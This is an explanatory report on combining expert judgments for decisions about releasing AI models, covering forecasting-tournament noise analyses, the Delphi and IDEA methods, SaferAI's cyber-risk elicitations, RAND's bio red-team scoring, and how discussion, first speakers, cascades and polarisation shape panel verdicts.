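Most of the evidence that combining judgments works comes from forecasting. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored tournaments in which thousands of volunteers estimated the probability of world events, such as Serbia becoming an official candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011. One entrant, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned some participants to a tutorial on probability and some to teams whose members could debate each other's forecasts. Each year it also grouped the most accurate 2%, called "superforecasters", into their own teams.

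Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, asked why some of these groups did better than others. Their model explains a forecaster's error in terms of information, noise and bias, which they illustrate with coin tosses. A forecaster has to estimate the probability that two tosses of a fair coin will both come up heads. With no other information, the right answer is 25%. If the forecaster learns the result of the first toss, the right answer becomes either 0% or 50%. This variation counts as information because it depends on the actual result. A forecaster who mistakenly watches an unrelated coin will also answer 0% or 50%, but that variation is noise. A forecaster who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36% before seeing any toss, which is bias.

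Noise in this sense is any variation in forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome, not only disagreement between judges. It includes errors that several people share and the excessive confidence that random error produces, so averaging would not remove all of it.

Satopää and colleagues analyzed forecasts made 30 days before each question was settled. Each comparison used between 87 and 191 questions, typically with 50 to 120 forecasters per group on each question. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The last three columns show how much each source contributed to the improvement, as a percentage of the first group's score.

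| Comparison | Brier score | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained to trained individuals | 0.21 to 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Trained individuals to trained teams | 0.19 to 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Trained teams to superforecasters | 0.14 to 0.08 | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |
| Untrained individuals to superforecasters | 0.19 to 0.08 | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% |

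Noise reduction contributed the most every time. This was most surprising for the training, which was designed to reduce biases such as neglecting how often similar events happen. Satopää and colleagues also estimated that removing all noise would cut the Brier score by about 50%, while removing bias and supplying the missing information would each cut it by about 25%.

The superforecasters were selected for their accuracy, so their results describe good forecasters and don't show how much an organisation could improve ordinary ones. The model also doesn't explain all of the improvement, since its three contributions in the bottom row add up to 47%, while the actual scores improved by more than half. Noise reduction is not always the largest contribution. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) applied the same split to language models trained to forecast under different scoring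 rules. The version rewarded with the Brier score gained more from better information than any other version did, and little from less noise. Two other versions became noisier, which offset some of their gains from lower bias and better information.

*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up, compared pooling rules on the tournament data. Averaging the probabilities of untrained individuals improved the expected Brier score by 0.07 through noise reduction, but lost about 0.02 of that gain by pulling forecasts towards 50% and blurring real differences in knowledge. Trimming removed most of the extra bias. Averaging on a stretched scale, similar to the odds rule, did too, and left the forecasters' bias and information roughly unchanged. Enlarging the crowd from 5 people to 75 improved the score only a little more, as the variance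 formula predicts when forecasters' errors are correlated.

For ordinary forecasters, rules fitted to past questions did better than a simple average, mainly by shifting the average and making it more extreme. For superforecasters, a simple average did about as well as more elaborate rules, except shortly before a question was settled. Satopää and colleagues suggest that organisations which plan to average should first give everyone the same information, so that the remaining disagreement is mostly noise. This suits release panels, provided that members receive the evidence without one another's conclusions.

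### When nobody learns the answer

The variance formula and Page's theorem are mathematical results, so they hold for any panel. Their practical value depends on the correlation of the errors and the size of the bias, and measuring either requires the true answers. The tournament results also depend on known answers, because researchers cannot calculate a Brier score, an accuracy weight or the right amount of extremising until they know what happened. In Davis-Stober and colleagues' sports data, the final scores were the known answers.

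Release panels rarely get that kind of feedback. If a panel blocks a model, nobody finds out what the model would have done in public. If it approves one and nothing terrible happens, the risk may have been negligible or the company may have been lucky. Even if each of twenty releases carried a 5% risk of catastrophe, there would be a 36% chance that none caused one, so a clean record could hardly distinguish an expert who always said 5% from one who always said 0.1%. A catastrophe would settle the matter, but the harm would be unacceptable. Some questions, such as whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, may have no correct answer until somebody defines the words.

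Simple rules, such as taking the mean or median, are more attractive for release decisions than for forecasting tournaments because they don't require knowing who has been right before. Without that knowledge, weights and extremising factors would be guesses, even though they would look like measurements.

A company can still build a partial record of its panel members' accuracy by asking them questions whose answers will be known within weeks. Before an outside test, for example, each member could predict how many of the 226 challenges in Irregular's hardest suite the next model will solve, or whether anyone will report a working jailbreak within a month of release. After a few dozen questions, the company could estimate its experts' shared bias and the correlation of their errors, and see whether some members deserve more weight. Skill at predicting test scores may not carry over to judging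 catastrophes, so the weights should stay close to equal. The record would still be useful if it showed that all the members underestimate the next model's scores by a similar amount, because averaging their estimates can't reveal a shared bias.

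## The Delphi method

The Delphi method uses experts' reasons as well as their numbers, while pooling rules use only the numbers. Panel members answer a question anonymously, see the spread of the group's answers and the arguments behind them, and then answer again. The second answers usually lie closer together than the first, but it is much harder to find out whether they are also more accurate.

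### Origins at RAND

The Delphi method comes from RAND, an American research organisation founded just after the Second World War. According to McKiernan (2007), military planners wanted a closer link between operations and new technology, and the limits of forecasting with probabilities soon became clear. Records of past wars provide little information about weapons that nobody has built, so RAND's researchers looked for a systematic way to question experts.

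Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published an early experiment with the Delphi method in 1963. Its core principles have changed little since then. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which uses AI models as the experts, lists them as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. In the 1970s, Harold Sackman criticized the method so strongly that the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* devoted a whole issue to responses.

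### The procedure

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new model would help criminals write malware. A facilitator first has to turn this into a question that every expert will interpret the same way. The question should specify the attacker, the target, the time available and what counts as success. If it only asks "How dangerous is the model?", one expert may think of teenagers and another of foreign intelligence services.

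Each member then answers alone and gives reasons. The facilitator should keep these answers, because they are the only record of how noisy the panel was before its members influenced one another.

Next, the facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers, such as the median and the range of the middle half, along with the reasons but without names. Members can't tell whether an objection came from a junior employee, and a senior scientist can change an answer without backing down in public. OTexts' *The Delphi method*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, points out that the experts depend on the facilitator to pass on important information because they never meet. If the summary says that most members found the safeguards adequate but omits the one comment describing a way around them, the second round will do little more than show which view is most popular.

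Members then revise their answers or keep them, and the facilitator decides whether to run another round. *Towards an Understanding of Developer Experience-Driven Transparency in Software Ecosystems* (2025), which used Delphi on a software question, lists three stopping rules: consensus, stable answers, or a fixed number of rounds. It defined consensus as the middle half of the answers spanning no more than one point, with a standard deviation of at most 1.5. Skulmoski (2007) says a panel can also stop once its members have exchanged enough information.

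For a safety panel, stability seems a better stopping rule than consensus. It lets the panel finish with four members at 25% and one at 80%, if that is what they still think after reading one another's reasons. A consensus rule gives the facilitator a motive to keep asking until the dissenter gives in. Once the rounds end, the facilitator pools the final answers with a method chosen in advance, such as taking the median.

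### Why a second answer might be better

Delphi should improve accuracy if less informed members change their answers more than well informed ones. An assessor who has studied an incident's logs has little reason to change a score because a colleague guessed a higher one, but the colleague has good reason to change after reading what was in the logs. The panel's answer then moves towards those of the best informed members, even though the facilitator doesn't know who they are.

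But people can also change their estimates for worse reasons. Suppose an incident has a true severity of 40. Two well-informed assessors give it 40 and 45, and three less informed ones give it 60, 70 and 90. The table shows three ways the second round could go.

| | Scores | Median | Mean | Noise (standard deviation) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 40, 45, 60, 70, 90 | 60 | 61 | 18.0 | 765 |
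| Everyone moves halfway to the median | 50, 52.5, 60, 65, 75 | 60 | 60.5 | 9.0 | 501 |
| The less informed move halfway to 40 | 40, 45, 50, 55, 65 | 50 | 51 | 8.6 | 195 |
| The well informed move halfway to 90 | 60, 65, 67.5, 70, 90 | 67.5 | 70.5 | 10.3 | 1,036 |

Noise falls by more than 40% in all three versions, so a facilitator who looked only at the spread could not tell them apart. Yet the panel's median improves by ten points in one, worsens by 7.5 in another and stays the same in the third.

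The most common danger is probably that everyone drifts towards the median, because people can do this without learning anything. The drift makes individual scores more accurate on average here, since the worst ones improve a lot. But a company that acts on the median gains nothing, because the median stays the same as long as nobody crosses it. The company gets the same answer as in the first round, with a misleading appearance of agreement.

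Well-informed panelists can give way to less informed ones when the people who know least are the most confident. Anonymity helps a little, because a histogram of the panel's estimates doesn't show how confident each person sounds. It would help more to ask everyone who changes an answer which fact or argument persuaded them. If most changes come without a reason, the first-round estimates are probably a better guide to what the panel knows than the revised ones.

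### Rowe and Wright's review

The main evidence that Delphi improves accuracy comes from Rowe and Wright's 1999 review of experiments, *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*. It compared Delphi with the simpler methods of pooling answers from people who never interact and letting people talk in an ordinary meeting.

| Delphi compared with | Delphi did better | Delphi did worse | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
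| Pooled answers without interaction | 12 studies | 2 studies | 2 studies |
| Ordinary meetings | 5 studies | 1 study | 2 studies |

The first result is fairly strong. If Delphi were no better or worse than pooling, and the studies were independent, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur only about 1% of the time. For a split of 5 to 1, the figure is about 22%, so the advantage over ordinary meetings could easily be due to chance. Also, counting studies doesn't show how much accuracy improved. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures.

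They also warn that the typical laboratory version differs in important ways from the original method, which makes the results hard to generalise. An editorial introduction to the review, *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, adds that validation studies are few and often fail to describe the relevant conditions. Part of the difficulty is unavoidable, because experiments need questions with known answers and RAND wanted a method for questions without them. A panel assessing a model's ability to cause a catastrophe has to assume that the benefit found in experiments applies to its own questions.

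### When dissenters leave

A Delphi panel can also appear to converge because people drop out. In an earlier example, five experts estimated a danger at 10%, 20%, 25%, 30% and 80%. Suppose the expert who said 80% gets tired of defending an unpopular answer and skips the second round, while the other four repeat their estimates. The mean falls from 33% to 21%, and the standard deviation falls from 24 points to 7, although nobody has changed their mind.

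Drop-out is common enough in Delphi studies that it can affect the results. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) describes a two-round Delphi on European AI policy with 29 experts, in which the number of academics fell from eight to six. The two who left did not necessarily hold unusual views. A facilitator can check whether those who left differed from those who stayed by comparing the two groups' first-round answers, and can measure convergence only among people who answered both rounds.

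### Discussion between two private estimates

Anonymous comments are a slow way to discover that two experts have understood a question differently. The IDEA protocol, a variant of Delphi, lets them talk. Its name stands for the four steps:

1. **Investigate.** Members study the question and the evidence, then record a private estimate.
2. **Discuss.** They see one another's estimates and talk about the differences with a facilitator.
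3. **Estimate.** Each member privately records a second estimate.
4. **Aggregate.** The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically.

The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and encourage critical thinking, and members don't have to agree by the end. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2016 study by Hanea and colleagues as evidence that such discussion makes answers more accurate. The paper's own study was a pilot of the protocol by SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, and had no correct answers to check against.

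Experts answer a full IDEA question with four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. The confidence figure matters because people interpret "plausible" differently. Two experts might both give a range of 20% to 40% when one is 90% sure of it and the other only 50%.

### Two groups, two answers

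SaferAI's pilot is especially useful because it ran two panels at once. The experts estimated how likely a cybercrime group was to create working malware with the help of an AI model. They had to start from a baseline of 25%, the group's chance of success without AI. For each estimate, they were told the hardest exercise the imagined model could solve in Cybench, a collection of hacking challenges. They had seven and a half minutes to read about the exercise and record a first estimate, five minutes to discuss it, and two and a half to revise.

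Murray and colleagues put experts from the same organisation into different groups and gave both groups the same material. They published every expert's answers, so readers can calculate how far each group's answers moved.

| Hardest exercise (time taken by the fastest human team) | Group A, first and second mean | Group B, first and second mean | Gap before discussion | Gap after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
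| 7 minutes | 30.0%, 28.3% | 41.8%, 27.0% | 11.8 points | 1.3 points |
| 42 minutes | 43.0%, 41.5% | 27.4%, 27.7% | 15.6 points | 13.8 points |
| 123 minutes | 40.0%, 39.0% | 30.0%, 30.0% | 10.0 points | 9.0 points |
| 244 minutes | 51.7%, 58.3% | 33.5%, 33.0% | 18.2 points | 25.3 points |
| 330 minutes | 70.0%, 71.7% | 37.5%, 38.0% | 32.5 points | 33.7 points |

Discussion worked very well on the easiest exercise. One member of group B first answered 75%, while nobody else in either group went above 35%. After the discussion, that member changed to 30%. Some experts had understood the early questions differently from others, so five minutes of conversation probably cleared up a misunderstanding.

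The 244-minute exercise is more worrying because estimates converged within each group while the gap between the groups grew from 18 points to 25. In group A, the first estimates ran from 40% to 60% and the second from 55% to 60%. In group B, the two experts first said 32% and 35%, and then both said 33%. Anyone watching only one of the groups would have seen disagreement shrink and thought the exercise had succeeded.

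Each group had settled on its own argument. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve hard exercises would help them a great deal. Group B thought that the exercises were too tidy to be good evidence about real malware, which involves many connected problems, and that few criminals would know how to use a model well. Both arguments are sensible. A company that had convened only one of these groups would have gotten an estimate of either 72% or 38% for the most capable model, depending on which group it chose.

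This looks like panel-to-panel noise, but only five experts have published answers for the three hardest exercises, three in group A and two in group B, so part of the gap may reflect who happened to be in each group. From the second exercise on, the first estimates were also not fully independent, because members had already heard one another's views. One member of group B wrote next to an estimate for the last exercise that discussion had shifted their attention to whether the challenge resembled a real network. Collecting all the first estimates before any discussion would have avoided this. A final exchange of arguments between the groups could have shown whether either argument still held up after the groups had heard both.

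The question's wording was also unclear. Experts asked what defences the victim had, how long the criminals could take, and whether the model could solve an exercise every time or had done so only once. Murray and colleagues excluded two further experts after confirming in conversation that they had misinterpreted the question. That was reasonable here, but organisers need to be careful with such exclusions, because it can be hard to tell a misreading from dissent.

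### Fifty estimates each

SaferAI then used the protocol on a complete model of a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. These experts estimated ten factors, including the number of attackers, the chance that each step of an attack succeeds, and the damage, at five levels of AI ability. Each expert had to produce 50 estimates, with a range and reasons for each, and then revise them after an online workshop. Such an exercise takes weeks or months.

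Even after two rounds, the experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew with the difficulty of the exercises that the AI could solve. Some of the disagreement probably reflects real uncertainty about how much advanced models would help criminals. Some of it arises because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while an estimate of the number of attackers has no upper limit.

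The ransomware study also tested whether experts were less certain when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, it calculated the correlation between the width of their ranges and the distance of their best guesses from the group's average. A high correlation means that the expert gave wider ranges when further from the average. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. Murray and colleagues take a low correlation as a possible sign of overconfidence or underconfidence, though they acknowledge that every expert might be far from the true value. An expert who had found something the others missed would also be right to be certain while far from the average, but would score badly on this test.

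Some answers suggested inattention. One expert's estimate was a third of the baseline for attacks without AI, which would mean that AI made the attackers less effective. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. Either answer could be deliberate, but a facilitator should ask about it before the final round, since asking takes far less effort than running another workshop.

To combine the results, Murray and colleagues turned each expert's answers into a probability distribution and ran simulations that drew on one randomly chosen expert at a time, rather than reducing the panel to a single median. A dissenter among nine experts therefore shaped about one ninth of the simulated outcomes, and the final range still reflected the disagreement. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

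### RAND's scoring panel

RAND's 2024 red-team study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, used a similar sequence of private scoring, discussion and a second round of private scoring. Teams playing attackers had written plans with or without help from chatbots available in 2023. Those chatbots are long out of date, but the scoring is still a useful example of a face-to-face Delphi.

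Eight experts rated the feasibility of the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Four judged the biology and four judged the operations. They submitted scores before a two-day meeting. For each plan, the expert with the lowest score spoke first, followed by the expert with the highest. The others then added points that nobody had raised. The study's results are based on the final scores the experts submitted after the discussion.

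The advantage of this order is that the people who disagree most explain themselves before a majority can form. But it gives up anonymity, and always starting with the lowest scorer could pull the other scores down. Scores did fall, by more than half a point on average, but it is unknown whether the speaking order contributed. A future panel could test this by choosing at random whether the lowest or highest scorer speaks first.

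One plan arrived late and was not discussed at the meeting, and only four experts scored it. Its combined score of 5.24 was the highest of all 15 plans, slightly above the 5.11 given to a plan that had gone through the full procedure. If its score had fallen by the typical amount after discussion, it would not have ranked first. An organisation that compares red-team findings should therefore put all of them through the same number of rounds.

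According to Mouton and colleagues, the experts had mostly agreed from the start and changed their scores only modestly, so future panels could discuss just the plans with large discrepancies. That would save time, but nobody would re-examine a plan that all the experts had misjudged in the same way. The half-point fall shows that discussion can change the level of the scores even where there is little disagreement.

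### 272 experts and 24 risks

In a much larger exercise, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, ranging from fraud to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025. Experts rated the severity of only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. Between rounds, they saw histograms of the group's answers, anonymous comments, and AI-written summaries of those comments.

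For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. Assuming that companies and governments took no additional measures, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

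The paper's main results do not show how far the estimates moved between rounds, so readers cannot tell how much disagreement the procedure removed. The survey also pre-filled people's earlier answers, which saved effort but made it easiest to leave an answer unchanged. Of the 272 experts, 58 (21%) did not complete all three rounds. The data are public, so other researchers could separate real changes of mind from the effects of drop-out.

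The experts still disagreed considerably at the end. The 95% confidence interval for the 21.5% figure, 16.9% to 26.4%, describes the uncertainty of the average, so its narrowness doesn't show that the experts agreed. With about 120 raters, that interval implies a standard deviation of roughly 27 points among individual answers, so some experts must have given a far higher probability than others. Saeri and colleagues confirm that disagreement about severity was greatest over the chance of catastrophe, the figure that matters most for a decision about dangerous models.

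The experts also rated, on scales from 1 to 5, how vulnerable various groups were to each risk and how responsible they were for addressing it. For these ratings, the study did define consensus, requiring at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to match it exactly (the supplement says more than 50%). Vulnerability ratings with a median of 5 met this standard 81% of the time, compared with 14% for those with a median of 3. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's website, likewise reports that consensus was strongest at the extremes. Part of this pattern follows from the definition, because a median of 5 means that at least half the experts chose 5, while a median of 3 is possible even if the answers are spread evenly from 1 to 5.

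Vague wording and a gap in the severity scale added noise. One scenario asked experts to assume "pragmatic" measures against AI risks but did not specify them, because the researchers feared that details would anchor people's answers. The researchers acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. The severity scale had no level for a loss of $50 billion, since the fourth level ended at $10 billion and the fifth began at $100 billion. Experts also interpreted the questions about the welfare of AI systems so differently that the researchers left those ratings out of their main charts.

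None of these problems shows whether the estimates are too high or too low, but there are other reasons to suspect they are too high. The participants were specialists in AI risk with no track record as forecasters. Some had volunteered, and people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. If those higher probabilities reflect an error the specialists share, more rounds would not remove it.

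Readers can easily mistake expert estimates for measurements. A headline on the MIT website states as fact that 18 of the risks "carry ≥10% probability of catastrophic outcomes", although the sentence below it attributes the figure to experts. According to the paper, its numbers "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

The forecasts run until 2030, but five years without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence that the panel had been too pessimistic. As Saeri and colleagues point out, the risks are probably linked, so if one doesn't occur, the others may not either.

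## How discussion changes a panel's judgment

Open discussion usually brings the members of a panel closer together, but separate panels may end up as far apart as before, or further. After SaferAI's two groups discussed the same hacking exercise, the gap between their estimates grew from 18 points to 25. A company that convenes only one panel sees the agreement within it but can't see how much another panel would differ. Experiments with grant reviewers and mock juries give reasons to distrust that agreement, though in other experiments people gave much better answers after talking.

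### Four panels and one pool of grant applications

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's largest funder of biomedical research, uses panels of scientists to score grant applications. The panels' meetings are confidential, so Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, set up four panels of their own. They recruited 42 experienced reviewers and gave them applications from a shared pool of 25 on cancer research. Three panels met in person and one met by video.

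The panels followed NIH procedure. Three reviewers read each application closely and gave it a preliminary score from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). The panel then discussed the half of its applications with the best average scores, spending about 15 minutes on each. Afterwards the three reviewers announced their final scores, and the other members scored privately, normally staying within the range the three had set. That custom alone would produce some agreement within a panel, even if its members disagreed.

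Pier and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance.

| Scores | Alpha within panels | Alpha between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary, all applications | 0.090 | 0.231 |
| Preliminary, discussed applications only | −0.224 | −0.012 |
| Final, the three assigned reviewers | 0.553 | 0.095 |
| Final, whole panel | 0.665 | −0.052 |

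*Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, a slide presentation by two members of the team (Carnes and Pier, 2017), reduces this to three alphas: 0.08 among individual reviewers, 0.67 within panels after discussion, and −0.05 between panels after discussion. These match the paper, but the 0.08 covers every application and the −0.05 covers only those that panels discussed, so the two are not a clean before-and-after comparison. For the discussed applications, alpha between panels was already −0.012 before discussion. The alphas therefore show that discussion didn't bring the panels closer to agreement, but they don't show that it increased disagreement between them.

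For the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, the average gap between the highest and lowest panel scores grew from 0.71 points before discussion to 1.31 after (p = 0.051). This increase may overstate the effect of discussion. Panels discussed only applications that had done well in the preliminary round, so the earlier averages were close together at the good end of the scale. The gap would probably have widened somewhat even if the reviewers had rescored the applications without discussing them.

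Pier and colleagues also report that different panels disagreed most about the applications on which each panel's own members converged most (a correlation of magnitude 0.61, p = 0.005). They seem to have counted ten applications as 20 data points. With ten data points, the p-value would be about 0.06, so this result is suggestive at best.

Two panels discussed the same application, given the pseudonym Molloy, and reached different scores. Both started from a preliminary average of 3.0, on a scale where lower is better. At the end of one discussion, all three reviewers announced a 4. The chair remarked that the panel had raised "pretty serious concerns" and that 4 was a very good score, and all three promptly changed to 5. The other panel stayed at 3.0. The chair's remark contained no new information about the application, but it accounted for half of the final two-point gap.

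Pier and colleagues call this kind of exchange score calibration talk. They found 71 instances, lasting 31 minutes altogether. In 56 of them, reviewers explained their own scores, and in the other 15, a reviewer challenged a colleague's score. Panels with more challenges changed more scores, with a correlation of 0.98, but there were only four panels, far too few to show that the challenges caused the changes.

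*Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, a later study by the same University of Wisconsin–Madison group, suggests why discussion matters. Each reviewer was consistent in how they turned an application's weaknesses into a score, but different reviewers did it differently. A panel that discusses scores can settle on a shared meaning for "4", but another panel will settle on a different one. Pier and colleagues suggest having every panel score the same standard applications as a benchmark, which would work like the reference cases on a severity scale.

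Earlier studies had similar results. Fogelholm and colleagues (2012), whom Pier and colleagues cite, randomly divided 30 reviewers between two panels and gave both panels the same 65 Finnish grant applications. Discussion did not make the scores more reliable. Hofer and colleagues (2000) studied reviewers of medical care who worked in pairs, and found that discussion raised agreement within each pair but not between pairs, according to *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020).

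Discussion may not matter much for most grant applications. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that it moves only 10% to 13% of proposals across the funding line. But these are presumably the close cases, which are the main reason an AI company convenes a panel, so discussion may matter more for its panels.

None of this research shows whether the scores became more accurate, because nobody knows what score an application deserved. Pier's panels also knew that no funding depended on their scores, although 78% of those who answered a survey said the meeting was very similar or identical to a real one.

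### The first speaker

In a simple model, panel members can agree more while their verdict becomes less predictable. Suppose five judges make independent estimates with a standard deviation of 20 points. One speaks first, and the other four each move halfway towards that person's number. This halves the gap between every pair of members, so the typical spread within the panel falls from 20 points to 10.

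The first speaker's estimate originally had a weight of 0.2 in the panel's mean. Four half-steps towards it add 4 × 0.5 / 5, or 0.4, which brings its weight to 0.6. The other four estimates keep a weight of 0.1 each. For independent estimates, the variance of the mean is the variance of one estimate times the sum of the squared weights:

**variance of the panel's mean = 400 × (0.6² + 4 × 0.1²) = 160**

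The standard deviation is the square root of 160, or 12.6 points, up from 8.9 with five equal weights. The same calculation works for smaller and larger steps.

| How far the others move | Spread inside the panel | Standard deviation of the panel's mean | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 20 | 8.9 | 5 |
| A quarter of the way | 15 | 10.0 | 4 |
| Halfway | 10 | 12.6 | 2.5 |
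| All the way | 0 | 20.0 | 1 |

Five panelists might privately rate an incident 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, for a mean of 60. If the person at 80 speaks first and the others move halfway toward that rating, the mean rises to 70, but if the person at 40 speaks first and they do the same, it falls to 50. With a threshold of 65 for halting a deployment, the same people with the same evidence would halt it in the first meeting and allow it in the second.

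The model depends on what people move towards. If all five moved halfway to the group's average, the spread inside the panel would also fall to 10, but the mean would not change, so it would be no noisier than before.

AI researchers seem to behave in this second way when they review one another's papers. In 2020, Stelmakh and colleagues ran a randomised trial at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, on 1,544 papers about which reviewers disagreed. The organisers asked the most favourable reviewer to start the discussion for 755 papers and the least favourable reviewer to start it for the other 789. The reviewers who actually started had given average scores of 4.03 and 2.76 respectively, on a six-point scale. If the other reviewers had moved halfway to the first speaker, the two groups' average scores would have ended about 0.6 points apart, but no gap appeared. Reviewers on both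 sides had moved towards the middle.

The conference accepted 21% of the papers in the group where favourable reviewers were invited to speak first, and 25% in the other group. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the first speaker swayed the panel, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Only a little over half of the invited reviewers spoke first, which dilutes any effect, but a large effect would still have been visible.

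Older experiments found that the first solution proposed predicted a group's decision better than the average of its members' initial opinions. But in some of those studies the first speakers had volunteered to go first, and people who do that may be more forceful anyway. The ICML reviewers also wrote full reviews before seeing anyone else's, and they discussed the papers in writing over several days. Pier's reviewers wrote critiques beforehand too, but they had to announce their final scores face to face. Writing down an estimate beforehand may protect people from the first speaker's influence but not from a chair who questions their score in front of the panel.

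### Information cascades

An information cascade starts when people who speak in turn stop using their own evidence because the earlier opinions seem to outweigh it. Suppose each expert has studied a different part of a model's test logs and has a 70% chance of reaching the right conclusion alone. The first two experts both say the model is safe. The third, whose logs suggest danger, reasons that two opinions outweigh one and also says it is safe. The fourth hears three votes for safety, although only two of them reflect the voter's own evidence.

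If experts follow their own evidence whenever the known readings are tied, a cascade begins the first time a tie is followed by two readings that agree. Two readings are both right with probability 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.09. Otherwise they cancel out and the process starts again. The eventual cascade is therefore wrong with probability 0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 16%, however many experts are waiting to speak. A majority of nine experts who voted separately would be wrong 10% of the time, and a majority of 99 almost never.

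Real experts are unlikely to reason so neatly, but they do respond to other people's scores. Teplitskiy and colleagues showed scientific reviewers made-up scores and said they came from other reviewers. According to Rastogi, Song and colleagues (2024) in *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other*, the reviewers changed their own scores 47% of the time. They lowered 64% of the scores that had started high and raised only 24% of those that had started low. The reviewers did not speak in sequence, so the experiment shows the kind of influence that could produce a cascade, but not a complete cascade.

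If the chair of a panel judging AI systems asked members for their verdicts one at a time, the panel would be exposed to cascades, in which early verdicts sway later ones. A cascade would be especially hard to notice if members had divided the evidence between them, because each verdict would sound like a separate confirmation. If the first two members had both relied on the same flawed evaluation, even their agreement would provide no more evidence than one verdict.

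### Mock juries and group polarisation

American juries sometimes award punitive damages, which are added to the victim's compensation to punish the defendant. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000), in *Deliberating about Dollars*, studied how discussion changes these awards. More than 3,000 people eligible for jury service took part in over 500 mock juries. They judged personal injury cases alone before deliberating, so the experimenters could compare each jury's verdict with its members' earlier judgments.

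The juries' dollar awards were systematically higher than the median of their members' earlier awards. Sunstein and colleagues attribute this shift to a "rhetorical asymmetry", in which arguments for a higher award persuade people more than arguments for a lower one. Jurors probably find it awkward to argue for leniency towards a company that has injured somebody.

Deliberation also made the awards less predictable, instead of steadying individual jurors' already erratic dollar figures as hoped. In the error equation, the upward shift would be a bias if the jurors' private awards had been about right, but the added unpredictability is noise in any case.

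When juries rated how severely the defendant should be punished instead of naming a sum, however, discussion raised the high ratings and lowered the low ones. Psychologists call this group polarisation. After talking, a group tends to hold a more extreme version of the view its members already leaned towards. One explanation is that members of a group that leans one way know more arguments for that side, so most of the new arguments they hear push them further in that direction.

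Polarisation can help a panel separate serious cases from trivial ones if its members' first leaning was right, but when that leaning comes from a shared error, discussion strengthens the error. Suppose every member of a release panel trusts a benchmark that misses the model's best hacking techniques, so each privately thinks the model is probably safe. In the meeting, each member hears four others give reasons to trust the result and comes to think the model is clearly safe. SaferAI's group A may have polarised in this way, since it started with the higher estimate for one hacking exercise and then raised it further.

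Dollar amounts have no upper limit, and people who have never estimated the cost of a catastrophe have little to go on except the last number someone mentioned. AI panels face the same difficulty when they estimate damage in dollars, as OpenAI's definition of severe harm requires. The jury results suggest that such a panel should collect each member's estimate privately before discussion and trust an agreed dollar amount less than an agreed grade.

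### Facts that only one member knows

The best reason for a panel to meet is that its members know different things, but groups tend to spend their time on what everyone already knows. Psychologists study this with hidden profiles, exercises in which the facts favouring the best option are divided among the members, while everyone receives the facts favouring a worse one. In the original experiment (Stasser and Titus, 1985), groups of students chose a candidate for student president. When the best candidate's strengths were divided in this way, most groups chose someone else, although they could have identified the best candidate by pooling their information.

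Panels can miss facts that only one member knows, partly because a fact is more likely to come up when more members know it. If everyone who knows a fact has an independent 40% chance of mentioning it, a fact known to all five members comes up 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵), while a fact known to one member comes up 40% of the time. If the right verdict depends on three facts, each known to a different person, all three will come up in only 6% of meetings.

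The members of a panel judging an AI model might all have read a report in which the model scores poorly at writing malware. One member knows that the test cut off many attempts early. Another knows that the model does better with a different set of tools, and a third that the red team ran out of time. None of these facts is alarming alone, but together they mean the report is no evidence of safety. The meeting will open with the report, because everyone has read it.

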